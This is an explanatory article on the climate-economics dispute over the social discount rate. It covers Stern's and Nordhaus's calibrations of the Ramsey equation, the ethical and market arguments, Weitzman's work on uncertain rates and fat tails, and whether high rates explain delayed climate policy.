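# The social discount rate dispute in climate economics and whether it explains delayed climate policy

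## What a discount rate does to future climate damage

The social discount rate (r) is the yearly percentage by which a government or an analyst reduces the value of future consumption when comparing it with consumption today. Governments apply one to projects whose costs and benefits fall in different years, such as roads and dams. The effects of climate change last for centuries, so a difference of a few percentage points can determine whether the benefits of an emissions cut exceed its costs. In a 2006 review for the British government, the economist Nicholas Stern used a rate of about 1.4% and called for immediate deep cuts. William Nordhaus of Yale University used about 5.5% in his 2007 reply and favoured a low carbon price that rises over decades. Their dispute concerns what people alive now owe to future generations. It also bears on whether high discount rates are part of the reason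 climate policy came late.

### Early costs and late benefits

A ton of carbon dioxide emitted this year causes damage for centuries. A government that prevents the emission, by taxing fuel or closing a coal plant, imposes most of the cost now, but much of the damage it prevents would have happened after today's voters have died. Dietz, Groom and Pizer point out in *Weighing the costs and benefits of climate change to our children* that the benefits go to the present generation's children and their descendants. Greaves adds in *Discounting for climate change* that those who would pay are largely people living now in fairly rich countries, while those who would gain live mostly in poorer countries or are not yet born.

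Even on Stern's figures, climate policy costs more each year than it saves for decades. Rose, in *Comparing Time Present with Time Future*, read the damage off the review's graphs. In the baseline scenario, climate change costs 0.2% of income per person in 2050, 0.9% in 2100, 3.1% in 2150 and 5.3% in 2200. Stern estimated that holding greenhouse gases to an acceptable level would cost about 1% of world output every year, so the yearly cost exceeds the yearly damage until roughly 2100, even if the spending prevented all of the damage. In a scenario with stronger warming, damage reaches 2.9% by 2100 and so overtakes the cost some decades sooner. Brown, Moreno-Cruz and Caldeira (2020), in *Break-even year*, found a similar delay in Nordhaus's model, where an economically optimal policy that starts in the early 2020s begins to yield net benefits for the world around 2080.

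### Present value

Discounting turns an amount in some future year into its present value, the amount today that an analyst counts as equally good. The formula is

present value = future amount ÷ (1 + r)^t

where t is the number of years. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, gives the simplest case: at 5%, $100 in a year's time is worth $95.24 now. The fraction 1 ÷ (1 + r)^t is the discount factor. Greaves defines it by a choice: it is the largest amount of consumption worth giving up today to gain one more unit t years from now.

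The choice of discount rate makes little difference over a single year. A thousand dollars of damage next year has a present value of $986 at 1.4% and $948 at 5.5%. But each additional year discounts the damage again, so the two values differ more, proportionally, the later the damage occurs.

| Present value of $1,000 of damage | r = 1.4% | r = 3% | r = 5.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| in 50 years | $499 | $228 | $69 |
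| in 100 years | $249 | $52 | $5 |
| in 200 years | $62 | $2.71 | $0.02 |

The discount rate alone can determine whether a climate measure is worth its cost. For example, a measure might cost $100 today and prevent $1,000 of damage a century from now. At a discount rate of 1.4% a year, preventing that damage is worth more than twice the cost. At 3% it is worth only a little over half the cost, and at 5.5% about a twentieth.

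Rose ran the same kind of test on the whole of Stern's projection. He discounted 200 years of baseline damage and 200 years of spending at 1% of output, then divided the first sum by the second, so a ratio above 1 supports the spending. At 1.4% the ratio is 2.15. The Green Book, the British Treasury's manual for appraising public projects, uses rates that start at 3.5% and fall for later years, which give a ratio of 1.18. At 5% the ratio is 0.21, and at 10%, then the usual rate for public projects in New Zealand, it is 0.05. Every ratio is higher in the scenario with stronger warming (0.58 at 5%, for example), but the ratio still falls below 1 somewhere between the Treasury's rates and 5%. This rough calculation overstates the benefit by assuming that the spending prevents all the damage, which no realistic programme would do, and understates it by ignoring everything after 2200, where a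 large part of Stern's total lies.

### The social cost of carbon and the models behind it

Analysts usually discount future losses together, using the social cost of carbon, which is the present value of all the damage that one more ton of carbon dioxide does. A regulator can multiply it by the tons of emissions a rule would prevent and compare the result with the rule's cost. Older papers give the cost per ton of carbon, which can be divided by 3.67 to get the cost per ton of carbon dioxide.

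The social cost of CO2 comes from an integrated assessment model, a computer model that links the economy, emissions, warming and damage. Rennert, Errickson and colleagues (2022), in *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2*, describe four stages. The first projects population, economic output and the resulting emissions. The second uses a climate model to calculate concentrations, temperatures and sea levels. The third uses damage functions, which are equations linking warming to economic loss, to convert those changes into money. The fourth, discounting, converts the losses of all future years into a single present value. Because discounting comes last and doesn't change the climate projections, two analysts can agree on the warming and the dollar losses in 2150 and still publish very different costs. In Rennert and colleagues' model, the cost of a ton is $80 at a near-term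 discount rate of 3% and $185 at 2%.

Nordhaus's model is DICE, the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy, which he first developed around 1990. Barrage and Nordhaus (2024), in *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, describe its latest version. In each period the economy produces output, loses part of it to climate damage and spends part of it on cutting emissions; people consume or invest what remains. Damage in this version is 3.1% of output at 3 °C of warming and 7.0% at 4.5 °C. The program then searches for the path of investment and emission cuts that maximizes total welfare over all periods, with later welfare discounted. The discount rate in DICE therefore helps determine how early the cuts come as well as the price of a ton of emissions.

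### The Ramsey equation

Most of the dispute over the right rate runs through one formula:

r = δ + ηg

Economists name the formula after Frank Ramsey, a British mathematician who asked in 1928 how much of its income a nation should save. Others later derived it from his model, as the Cato Institute notes. The formula splits the discount rate into two reasons for giving a future dollar less weight.

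The pure rate of time preference, δ, is the rate at which welfare counts for less simply because it comes later. At 1.5% a year, a person's welfare 50 years from now counts for a little under half as much as the same welfare today. At 0.1%, it counts for 95% as much.

The other reason is that people in the future may be richer, and an extra dollar does less for a rich person than for a poor one. The yearly growth of consumption per person is g, and the consumption elasticity, η, measures how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. Doubling a person's consumption halves the value of one more dollar to them if η is 1, and cuts it to a quarter if η is 2. The product ηg is the discount for wealth, and even someone who cared about all generations equally would apply it. If climate change or anything else made people poorer over time, this discount would be negative, and a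 dollar of loss in the future could count for more than a dollar now.

The two calibrations at the centre of the dispute are these:

| | δ | η | g | r = δ + ηg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern, 2006 | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| Nordhaus, 2007 | 1.5% | 2 | about 2% | about 5.5% |

Parts of the Stern review's algebra gave readers the impression that 0.1% was the whole discount rate. Rose reconstructed Stern's 1.4% from the growth forecast and from papers that the Treasury posted afterwards. Nordhaus's first response to Stern, in 2006, adds to the confusion by using "social discount rate" for δ alone. His rates have also changed. Greaves lists his 2008 work at δ = 1% and r = 5%, and Barrage and Nordhaus now use a near-term rate of 4.5% that declines over time.

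Pure time preference (δ), or impatience, accounts for 1.4 of the 4.1 percentage points between the two rates, and η and g account for the other 2.7. With Nordhaus's δ and Stern's η and g, r is 2.8%, and $1,000 of damage in a century is worth $63 today, compared with $249 at Stern's rate. With Stern's δ and Nordhaus's η and g, r is 4.1% and the same damage is worth $18. Someone could therefore accept Stern's view that later generations matter as much as earlier ones and still end up much closer to Nordhaus's rate, if they expect fast growth and care a good deal about the gap between rich and poor.

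### The two positions

Stern led the British government's economic service when he published the *Stern review on the economics of climate change*. It concludes that the benefits of strong, early action far outweigh the costs of not acting. He estimated that unchecked climate change would do harm equal to losing at least 5% of world output every year, "now and forever", and perhaps 20% or more once he counted a wider range of risks. He set δ near zero on ethical grounds, at 0.1%, to allow only for the chance that future generations will not exist.

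Nordhaus chose his parameters so that the model would reproduce the returns investors earn in real markets. He agreed with Stern that governments should price emissions but disagreed about how high the price should start. In *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change*, Nordhaus (2006) described a "climate-policy ramp" that begins with modest emissions cuts and tightens over the decades, while societies first invest in capital, skills and research with higher returns. In the paper's DICE run, which used an older calibration with δ starting at 3%, the best policy cut emissions by 6% in 2005, 14% in 2050 and 25% in 2100.

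### The discounting explanation

The claim that discounting delayed climate policy joins an argument about a formula to a story about governments. It holds only if four things are true:

1. High discount rates produce gradualist advice.
2. That advice reaches governments.
3. Governments act on it.
4. Without it, they would have done more.

Theory and model experiments can test whether high discount rates lead to gradualist advice. The cleanest experiment changes only the discount rate in one model. If a slow start is still optimal at Stern's rate, the advice depends more on some other assumption, such as mild damage or expensive clean energy. Surveys of economists and market data can show whether the rates in the models were high compared with what economists believed or what savers earned.

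Determining whether the advice reached governments requires documents such as committee reports, briefings, testimony and speeches. Publication in an economics journal is not evidence that a minister had heard of a paper, and advice cannot explain a decision made before it was given.

Regulatory records show whether the discount rate affected officials' decisions. The United States is a natural test case because its official social cost of carbon has changed so much. According to the Cato Institute, the figure for a ton emitted in 2020 was $42 under President Obama, $7 or less in President Trump's first term and $190 under President Biden, with changes in the discount rate causing much of the difference. If the figure affected decisions, some rules should have passed at one value and failed at another. A correlation between strict rules and high values would not be enough to show this, because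 an administration that already wants weak rules can pick a high discount rate to justify them. A government can also make decisions without the figure. At the start of his second term, Trump ordered agencies to stop considering it.

The hardest part of the argument to establish is that governments would have done more if economists had given different advice, because nobody can observe that world. But we can look for other causes strong enough to have produced the same result. Jaeger (2023), in *Climate change and the problem of social cost*, identifies two. The first is that countries free-ride, because each bears the full cost of its own cuts but shares the benefit with everyone. The second, which Jaeger regards as the real source of the difficulty, is that the lag between costs and benefits leaves voters of median age worse off over their remaining years. Brown and colleagues make a related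 point with their break-even date of 2080, since even a policy that is best for humanity as a whole leaves the generation that starts it with a net loss. Such voters may be impatient, but economists did not choose that impatience, and these voters would resist a carbon tax whether the official analysis used a discount rate of 1.4% or 5.5%.

The answer also depends on whether policy is late compared with Stern's deep cuts, Nordhaus's ramp, or a government's own target. A country that followed the ramp would be decades behind by Stern's standard but on time by Nordhaus's. In 2006 Nordhaus wrote that his modest path, if governments followed it, would go far beyond the reductions then under way. A high discount rate might explain the gap between his path and Stern's, but it cannot explain why governments did less than he advised.

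## The ethical case for a near-zero rate and the market case for a higher one

Stern chose the pure rate of time preference (δ) on ethical grounds, while Nordhaus matched his parameters to market returns. For Nordhaus, those returns measure what society gives up when it spends money to cut emissions, so an economist can defend a high discount rate without believing that future people matter less.

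### Impartiality between generations

Stern argued that a person's welfare counts the same whenever that person lives. This idea predates climate economics. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick wrote that "the time at which a man exists cannot affect the value of his happiness". In 1928, Ramsey called the discounting of later welfare ethically indefensible and attributed it to weak imagination. In *Climate Economics*, Heal (2008) compares a positive δ to valuing people in Asia differently from people in Africa.

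Greaves sets out two further arguments. In the first, a woman named Sarah could live either in this century or in the next. Her life would go slightly better in the next, and the choice affects no one else, so the later life seems plainly the better outcome. But at a δ of 1.5%, welfare a century later counts for only 23% as much, so the later life ranks as worse even if it is four times as good. The second argument concerns whether δ also applies to the past. If it does, a death in 1900 was worse than the same death today, which is absurd. If it applies only to the future, a government will turn down sacrifices that it later wishes it had made, and it can foresee this regret when it decides.

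William Cline, an American economist, applied the impartiality argument to climate change in 1992, 14 years before Stern's review. He used δ = 0, η = 1.5 and g = 1%, which give a discount rate of 1.5%, and, like Stern, he called for strong action. The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman describes the dispute over Stern's review as a repeat of one between Cline and Nordhaus more than a decade earlier. In *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* (2007), he traces Cline's and Stern's conclusions to their low discount rates.

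Some economists reject full impartiality. Kenneth Arrow argued that morality allows people to favour those close to them, as parents favour their own children, and that a positive δ applies the same permission across generations. Critics reply that Arrow confused what is valuable with what people must do. Someone can accept that a stranger's welfare is worth as much as their child's and still deny any duty to maximize the total. On this view, a limit on how much people must sacrifice belongs in a separate principle about obligations, and economists should not hide it in the discount rate.

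Nordhaus objected that Stern had picked one ethical theory among several. A society might aim only to leave each generation as much total capital as the last one had. Or it might follow the philosopher John Rawls and do the best for the poorest generation, which is the present one if growth continues. In that case, people alive now should consume more. But the Rawlsian rule doesn't require a positive δ. The standard formula yields this rule as η approaches infinity, as Mintz-Woo (2021) notes in *A philosopher's guide to discounting*. The rule treats all generations alike and differs from Stern's approach only in how much weight it gives to the gap between rich and poor.

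### Why Stern kept 0.1%

Strict impartiality between generations implies a δ of zero. Stern's 0.1% allows for the chance that something unrelated to climate change, such as a meteorite, wipes out humanity. Sidgwick had allowed for the same uncertainty. A yearly risk of 0.1% leaves humanity a 90% chance of surviving a century and a 37% chance of surviving a thousand years.

The allowance has critics on both sides. Heal considers the risk over the next two centuries small enough to ignore, and Nordhaus found the figure "only vaguely justified". Mintz-Woo argues that Stern's reasoning should have led to a higher number, since extinction is only one of the outside events that can stop a policy from delivering its benefit. For example, a later invention might remove carbon dioxide so cheaply that today's cuts prove unnecessary.

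A positive δ also has a mathematical justification. If δ is zero, total welfare over an endless future can be infinite under every policy, in which case the model cannot rank them. But Greaves reports that Partha Dasgupta, a Cambridge economist, has answered this argument. Any positive δ, however small, solves the problem, so the problem does not support a rate like 1.5%.

The 0.1% has little effect on the present value of damage a century away, lowering it from $275 to $249 for $1,000 of damage, but it has a large effect when losses continue forever.

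### What else the money could earn

A measure that costs $100 today and prevents $1,000 of damage in a century earns about 2.3% a year. Kelleher (2019), in *Reflections on the 2018 Nobel Memorial Prize Awarded to William Nordhaus*, uses this case to explain Nordhaus's argument. The same $100 might earn 6% a year in the markets, about the middle of the figures Nordhaus cited in 2007, and would grow to about $34,000 over the century. At that rate, a government could give people $1,000 in a hundred years by investing about $3 today. If it spends $100 on the climate measure instead, it leaves them poorer than if it had invested the $100.

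The argument rests on the interests of future people, so it applies equally whether δ is zero or 3%. Nordhaus put it in terms of national budgets, arguing that a country serves itself badly if it builds wind farms that yield 1% while it borrows at 5 or 10%. On this view, governments should use the market return as the discount rate, fund every climate project that beats it, and put the rest of their money elsewhere.

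Nordhaus also accused Stern of inconsistency, since Stern's low values for both δ and η cannot produce a market return of even 4%. If consumption grows at Stern's 1.3%, the Ramsey equation matches that return only if δ is 2.7% with η at 1, or η is 3 with δ at 0.1%. Nordhaus still called the review's results correct "in sign if not in size".

Cline answered with market evidence that safe American Treasury bills have historically returned about 1% a year after inflation, which is close to his 1.5% rate. Nordhaus replied that climate projects are not safe assets because their payoff rises and falls with the economy, so they should have to match the return on risky capital. Weitzman thinks that Cline neglected this point and that Nordhaus's side assumed the link between climate losses and economic growth without much evidence.

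### The fiscal-policy experiment

If the market rate is the right hurdle, people alive today should be able to pay for worthwhile emissions cuts without giving anything up. Nordhaus described how in his 2007 reply to Stern, using government debt. Kelleher recounts the scheme, and some round numbers show how it works:

1. A government orders an emissions cut that costs people alive today $100.
2. It borrows $100 and pays it to them, so their consumption stays where it was.
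3. Later governments roll the loan over. At 5.5% interest the debt reaches about $21,000 after a century.
4. The people then alive pay off the debt and enjoy the better climate.

If the cut prevents $30,000 of damage, later people gain $9,000 and nobody has made a sacrifice. If it prevents only $1,000, they lose $20,000 and would have been better off with the damage. Both generations can gain only if the cut earns more than the interest rate. In the experiment, the $100 comes out of other investment. Lenders who would have financed factories finance the compensation instead, so later people inherit a better climate but less ordinary capital.

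Heal reaches a similar conclusion by a different route, which he credits to the economist Duncan Foley. Emitters don't pay for the harm they do, so the world economy is inefficient, and a policy that corrects this can in principle leave everyone better off. Heal adds that whether everyone actually benefits depends on the institutions that distribute the gains.

The weak point in the opportunity-cost argument is that the $34,000 exists only if someone invests the $100 and nobody spends the proceeds for a century. A government that turns down a climate measure may keep taxes lower, and taxpayers may spend the money on cars and holidays. Their descendants then get neither the better climate nor the fund. Even if the fund survives, it might go to the investors' heirs rather than to a farmer on a flooded coast in Bangladesh. Economists say that a project passes the market test if the winners could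 compensate the losers, even if they never do.

Greaves clears up much of the disagreement by separating two comparisons. The market return shows whether a climate measure is better than another investment, whereas the Ramsey equation, with ethically chosen parameters, shows whether it is better than consuming the money now. The $100 measure returns 2.3% a year, so it is better than consuming the money at Stern's rate of 1.4% but worse than an investment returning 6%. The other investment is the best choice, but the climate measure is still better than doing neither. Likewise, Bjørn Lomborg, a Danish critic of climate policy, opposed emissions cuts because unfunded development projects in poor countries would yield more, but his comparison counts against the cuts only if somebody funds those projects instead.

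### The wrinkle

Nordhaus's best-known attack on the near-zero rate is a thought experiment in the 2007 reply. Scientists discover a wrinkle in the climate system that will reduce consumption by 0.1% from 2200 onwards, for ever. How much should people today pay, once, to remove it? Under Stern's parameters the answer is 56% of a whole year's world consumption. (The wrinkle in Nordhaus's 2006 draft was a tenth as large, and the payment there was 15%.)

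The calculation is short. When η is 1, losing 0.1% of consumption costs the same welfare however rich people are, namely 0.001 units a year. An endless stream of such losses, with δ at 0.1%, is worth 0.001 ÷ 0.001 = 1 unit in 2200. Discounting that for 200 years at 0.1% leaves 0.82 units today, which looks like 82% of a year's consumption. But a person who gives up most of a year's consumption loses more welfare with each further dollar. The payment x that costs exactly 0.82 units satisfies

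−ln(1 − x) = 0.82

and the solution is x = 0.56. Someone who lives on $10,000 a year would have to get by on $4,400 for a year, so that people who live on about $130,000 could avoid losing $130 a year.

Under Nordhaus's parameters, the loss grows with consumption at 2% a year while the discount rate is 5.5%, so its present value falls by 3.5% for each additional year it lies in the future. The justified payment is (0.001 ÷ 0.035) × e^(−0.035 × 200), or about 0.0026% of a year's consumption, which is 26 cents for the person who consumes $10,000 a year.

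The example shows that Stern's parameters give great weight to a future that nobody can forecast, since half of the wrinkle's value comes from losses after about 2890. The distant future also weighs heavily in Stern's own figures. In the review's scenario of strong warming with catastrophes and non-market harm, the average loss reaches 13.8% of output in 2200. Stern converted this path into a constant annual loss of 14.4%, which is higher than the loss in 2200 because the centuries after 2200 account for so much of the total.

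It proves less about impartiality between generations, as a few variations on the calculation show.

| | δ | η | g | Justified payment, as a share of one year's consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 56% |
| Stern, with a higher η | 0.1% | 2 | 1.3% | 0.4% |
| Stern, with a higher δ | 1.5% | 1 | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 0.003% |

Raising η to 2 removes nearly all of the payment without changing the weight given to each generation's welfare. A defender of Stern could accept that change and keep the ethical argument.

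A defender could also accept the 56% payment. With a yearly extinction risk of 0.1%, humanity can expect to last about another thousand years, and losing 0.1% of consumption each year adds up to a full year's consumption. The payment may seem absurd only because people find it hard to add up small losses over such a long time. The example also assumes that one payment removes the problem permanently, which no real policy could guarantee. If there is a further 1% chance each year that an invention makes the repair pointless, the justified payment falls from 56% to about 1%. This repeats Mintz-Woo's point about the 0.1% and suggests that Stern's δ was too low for effects this distant, even on his own principles.

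### How much a patient society would save

Stern's parameters also imply that people should save far more than they do. If capital earns 4% and welfare counts equally at all times, each generation should hold back a great deal so that later ones can have more. Weitzman derives the amount from the Ramsey equation. Suppose a family saves a constant share s of its income and reinvests it at the return r. Its consumption then grows at g = s × r, and putting this into the Ramsey equation gives

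s = (r − δ) ÷ (η × r)

With Stern's δ and η and a return of 4%, the savings rate s is 97.5%, and a higher return pushes it closer to 100%. Weitzman treats this result as a reductio ad absurdum. Arrow had made a milder version of the objection, with δ at zero and a savings rate of over two thirds, which the formula gives when η is 1.5. As Greaves notes, the demand to save this much is harder to accept than the familiar demand that rich people give most of their money to the poor, because here the poorer generation sacrifices for the richer one.

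Dasgupta agrees with Stern that all generations count equally, but he attributes the high savings rate to Stern's value of η. At the same 4% return, the savings rate falls to 49% if η is 2 and to about 33% if η is 3. Raising η also raises the discount rate. With Stern's δ and growth forecast, r becomes 2.7% when η is 2 and 4% when η is 3. The present value of $1,000 of damage in a century falls from $249 to $70 at the first rate and $20 at the second.

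Stern replied, in a 2008 paper with Simon Dietz and Cameron Hepburn, that consumption in the savings formula grows only because people save. If technical progress also raises incomes, later generations will be richer however much their ancestors save, and the best savings rate is lower for the same δ. This is a good answer to the 97.5% figure, which is calculated for an economy without technical progress, but it doesn't explain why η should be as low as 1.

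One way to judge η is to imagine taking money from someone with £50,000 to give to someone with £20,000, and ask how much could be lost along the way before the transfer does more harm than good. The answer is 60% if η is 1 and 84% if η is 2. Economists have also inferred η from income tax schedules by assuming that governments try to impose an equal sacrifice on every taxpayer. Stern did this in 1977 and got 1.97 for British taxes in 1973–74. A later study got 1.3 to 1.4 for the late 1990s.

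A higher η can either weaken or strengthen the case for cutting emissions. It gives less weight to damage suffered by people richer than us and more to damage suffered by people who are poorer, whether in poor countries or in futures where growth has failed. Models that track only average consumption leave out the differences within each generation. Weitzman accuses Stern of inconsistency because his review stressed the harm to the world's poor, which calls for a high η, but used the lowest plausible value to compare the present with the future.

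### Weitzman's verdict on both sides

Weitzman guessed that most economists would accept a "trio of twos", with δ and g at 2% and η at 2, which gives a discount rate of 6%. He tested these values on a simplified version of Stern's proposal, giving up 1% of world output now to prevent a 5% loss in a century. The benefit is 4.5 times the cost at Stern's parameters and about a tenth of the cost at Weitzman's. He pointed out that an η of 1, as Stern used, makes the growth rate irrelevant to this comparison. Faster growth increases the output lost in a century, but it also raises the discount rate enough to cancel that increase, leaving only Stern's δ of 0.1%. Weitzman called this stacking the deck. He also thought Stern should have been more open about how far his conclusions depended on a rate most economists would consider too low.

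Weitzman thought Stern's critics were too confident in a 6% rate. Economists do not know which market return applies to climate projects, and accounting for that uncertainty lowers the rate for damage a century away to perhaps 2–4%. He concluded that this justifies more urgency than the critics wanted but less than Stern did. He also thought both sides had neglected the best reason to cut emissions, which is to insure against a small chance of catastrophe, and that this risk might justify the urgency Stern wanted even though Stern's discount rate was too low.

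He still advised governments to increase emissions cuts gradually over the next decade or two, study the possible disasters, and decide later whether to go further. This is some evidence against the view that discounting explains delayed climate policy, since an economist who doubted the high rates and feared catastrophe more than most of his colleagues also recommended a slow start.

### Whether a descriptive rate can avoid ethics

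Mintz-Woo calls economists *descriptivists* if they set the parameters from data on the preferences people state or show through their behavior. *Prescriptivists* also draw on other considerations, such as moral theory. Nordhaus, the leading descriptivist in climate economics, defended his method as more democratic. He argued that market returns reflect how much people are willing to save for the future, whereas Stern had taken "the lofty vantage point of the world social planner" and imposed his own ethics on everyone else.

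Greaves collects several replies to this. People who discount their own old age are impatient about their own lives, but that is no evidence of how they think governments should treat people born in 2150. Future generations have no say in today's markets, and a government may have a duty to act as their trustee, as the economist Arthur Pigou believed. Others, including Stephen Marglin, hold that a democratic government should represent only its present citizens, so the appeal to democracy depends on a disputed theory of what governments are for. Stern was also publishing a report that voters and ministers were free to reject, and ethical argument is a normal part of democratic debate.

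Heal objects that the market return equals the proper discount rate only in an economy with no external effects such as pollution, no taxes that drive returns apart, and investors who foresee the whole future correctly. No such economy exists, and climate change may be the largest external effect in history. Heal is confident that δ should be zero and much less sure about η, growth or the return on capital, so he would reason from δ to the other values rather than use them to correct it. He also thinks it is a logical mistake to infer how people ought to treat their descendants from how they do behave.

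A more radical criticism comes from classical growth theory, which divides society into workers and owners of capital. *Discounting Nordhaus* relies on the Cambridge Theorem, which holds that the Ramsey equation describes how capitalists save. An economist who fits δ and η to market returns therefore gives the social planner capitalists' preferences and treats them as society's. The full argument also denies that the market return measures how productive capital is, which few mainstream economists would accept. A weaker version, which doesn't depend on classical growth theory, is that rich people do much more of the saving than poor people, so market returns give more weight to rich people's patience.

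The philosopher Kelleher accepts Nordhaus's method but objects to how he describes its result. Nordhaus says he chose his parameters to make accurate projections. His model then predicts how far countries, given their present preferences, would cut emissions if they could stop free-riding on each other. But Nordhaus calls the resulting path "optimal" and "economically desirable", which a minister will naturally take as advice. In a less-cited 2013 chapter, Nordhaus conceded that without further ethical assumptions the optimum "has no compelling normative properties".

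Kelleher also uses the experiment with debt to give the best defence of the market rate. Some emissions cuts would leave both present and future people better off if they could trade with each other. To find those cuts, an economist has to convert what future people would pay to avoid the damage into today's money and compare it with what present people would want in return for cutting emissions. Market interest rates are the right ones for this conversion because a loan between the generations would carry them. An economist who shares all of Stern's ethics would therefore still need a rate like Nordhaus's to find these cuts.

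Used in this way, the market rate identifies emissions cuts that need no sacrifice from anyone, provided governments arrange the compensation. It can't determine how much present people should sacrifice for further cuts, which was Stern's question. Nordhaus came close to saying this at a 2012 symposium. He said that if he could go back twenty years, he would separate climate policy, which removes the waste, from distributional policy, which decides how the generations share resources. He added that his own recommended policy, like Stern's, lay outside the range in which both present and future people gain.

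## Theory for harms that are uncertain, irreversible or hard to price

An economist can reject Stern's near-zero δ and still have grounds for cutting emissions early. Nobody knows what capital will earn in the distant future, warming might be catastrophic, it damages things that economic growth does not replace, and much of the harm is permanent. Economists have worked out what each of these facts implies for discounting. Their results bear on whether discounting explains delayed policy, because if a model can use Nordhaus's rates and still yield deep cuts, a high rate alone does not lead to gradualist advice.

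### Uncertain discount rates

Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, showed that uncertainty about future returns lowers the discount rate an analyst should use. Suppose the right rate for the next two centuries is either 1% or 7%, with equal odds. To find the expected present value of some future damage, an analyst has to average its present values at the two rates, which gives a very different answer from discounting at the average rate of 4%.

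| Present value of $1,000 of damage | in 50 years | in 100 years | in 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| at 1% | $608 | $370 | $137 |
| at 7% | $34 | $1.15 | $0.001 |
| average of the two values | $321 | $185 | $68 |
| at 4%, for comparison | $141 | $20 | $0.39 |
| single rate that gives the average value | 2.3% | 1.7% | 1.35% |

After a century the 7% case adds almost nothing, so the average is about half the 1% value. Halving a value has the same effect as adding 0.69 percentage points to the rate for 100 years, or 0.35 points for 200 years. The effective rate is therefore about 1.7% over 100 years and 1.35% over 200 years, and it keeps falling towards 1% over longer periods.

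Weitzman's proof covers any number of possible rates. The effective rate between one year and the next is an average of them, each weighted by its probability multiplied by its discount factor. Compounding shrinks the weights on high rates fastest, until the lowest rate has nearly all the weight. In the example, the year-to-year rate starts just below 4% and falls to 1.02% after a century.

The effective rate declines over time only if the uncertainty is persistent. If a coin toss picked 1% or 7% afresh every year, high and low years would even out and the effective rate would stay at 3.9%. *Discounting the Distant Future* (2000), a working paper from the research institute Resources for the Future, used two centuries of American interest rates to measure the effect. It fitted one model in which shocks to the rate last and another in which they fade, because the historical data cannot establish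 which is correct.

The present value also depends on when the uncertainty begins. If the rate is certain to be 4% for the next 50 years and then has an equal chance of becoming 1% or 7%, $1,000 of damage in a century has a present value of $45. That is more than the $20 at a steady 4%, but much less than the $185 when the rate is uncertain from the start.

Christian Gollier, an economist in Toulouse, raised the main technical objection. An analyst could just as well calculate the future value of today's money as the present value of future money. A dollar invested for a century grows to $2.70 at 1% and $868 at 7%. If the two rates are equally likely, the average is $435, so a climate measure would have to return $435 per dollar to compete. That is an effective rate of 6.3%, and it rises towards 7% over longer periods. The same two rates therefore seem to justify using either the lowest or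 the highest, depending on which calculation the analyst chooses.

Gollier and Weitzman (2010), in *How Should the Distant Future be Discounted When Discount Rates Are Uncertain?*, resolved the puzzle by accounting for how much a dollar is worth to its recipient. People are far richer after a century of 7% returns than after a century of 1% returns. When η is 1, people who plan their saving well consume the same amount today in both cases, so an extra dollar in a century is worth 321 times as much in the 1% future. With those weights, the climate measure has to return only $5.39 per dollar, again a rate of 1.7%. Other values of η change the figures, but the rate still falls towards the lowest possible one.

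Heal accepts the mathematics but is unsure what it should apply to. Putting odds on forecasts of the return on capital makes sense, but if the two rates stand for two ethical views, such as Stern's and Nordhaus's, it is less clear why a government should average them. He also worries that later governments will want to abandon a plan based on falling rates. Today's plan applies 1.02% to the year that starts a century from now, but a government in office then will want to start again at 4%, which is hard to defend unless people have learned something about returns in the meantime. Britain and France had nevertheless adopted declining rates by the time Cropper, Freeman and colleagues (2014) asked, in *Declining Discount Rates*, whether the United States should do the same.

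### The dismal theorem

Uncertainty about growth lowers the discount rate too. People who don't know how rich their descendants will be have a reason to set something aside in case they turn out poor. For a payoff that is certain, this adds a term to the Ramsey equation:

r = δ + ηg − ½η²s²

where s is the standard deviation of yearly growth. van der Ploeg (2020), in *Discounting and Climate Policy*, takes s to be 3.6%. If η is 2, the new term then lowers r by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

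The term is small because the formula assumes that people know s. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, asked what happens if they have to estimate it from limited experience. His model compares the present with a time about two centuries away, and the argument runs as follows:

1. The growth of consumption between the two dates, after climate damage, follows a bell curve whose spread nobody knows.
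2. People estimate the spread from a finite number of observations. The true spread might be much larger than the one they have seen, so they should expect extreme outcomes more often than a bell curve implies. Statisticians call such a distribution fat-tailed.
3. Each further halving of consumption makes an extra dollar four times as valuable, if η is 2. In a fat tail, the probability of each further halving shrinks much more slowly than that.
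4. The expected value of an extra dollar therefore has no limit, and people today should give up almost anything to guarantee their descendants one more unit of consumption.

Weitzman kept the answer finite by setting a minimum level of consumption. This minimum depends on how much society would pay to reduce the risk of its own destruction, by analogy with the value economists place on a statistical life. If that value is 100 times a person's yearly consumption, roughly what studies of individuals find, the minimum is 1% of today's consumption; if it is 1,000 times, the minimum is 0.1%. The *dismal theorem* states that as this value rises without limit, so does the amount people should pay for a guaranteed unit of future consumption, however much evidence they have gathered.

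The theorem assumes that losses have no known upper limit, that prior beliefs do not rule out a very large spread, and that people remain averse to risk however poor they become. Under these assumptions, the choice between Stern's δ and Nordhaus's makes little difference, because no ordinary discount rate can offset a term that grows without limit.

Weitzman's example is a doubling of greenhouse gases. Using 22 studies of the climate's sensitivity and an allowance for gases escaping from thawing soils, he estimated a 5% chance of eventual warming above 10 °C and a 1% chance of warming above 20 °C, though he called these estimates extremely crude. He did not recommend infinite spending, and in Weitzman (2011) he was more committed to the basic ideas than to their technical form. He hoped the problem would make economists less confident in their cost-benefit analyses of climate change and lead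 them to "adopt a more modest tone" (Weitzman 2011, quoted in Pannell Discussions' *Weitzman discounting*, 2019).

In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) replied that fat tails alone do not produce the result. In his simplified version, the probability of very low consumption shrinks in proportion to consumption raised to a power k, and the expected value of an extra dollar is infinite only if η is at least k + 1. He estimated k from large falls in output or consumption since the early twentieth century, including data on 188 countries from 1950 to 2007, and got values between about 2.3 and 4.5. If k is 3, η would have to be at least 4, which is higher than economists normally assume.

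Nordhaus also rejected the idea that an extra dollar becomes infinitely valuable as consumption approaches zero. That idea implies that humanity should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid, however small the chance of a collision. Finally, he used 400,000 years of Antarctic ice-core data to argue that the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide has an upper limit of about 12 °C.

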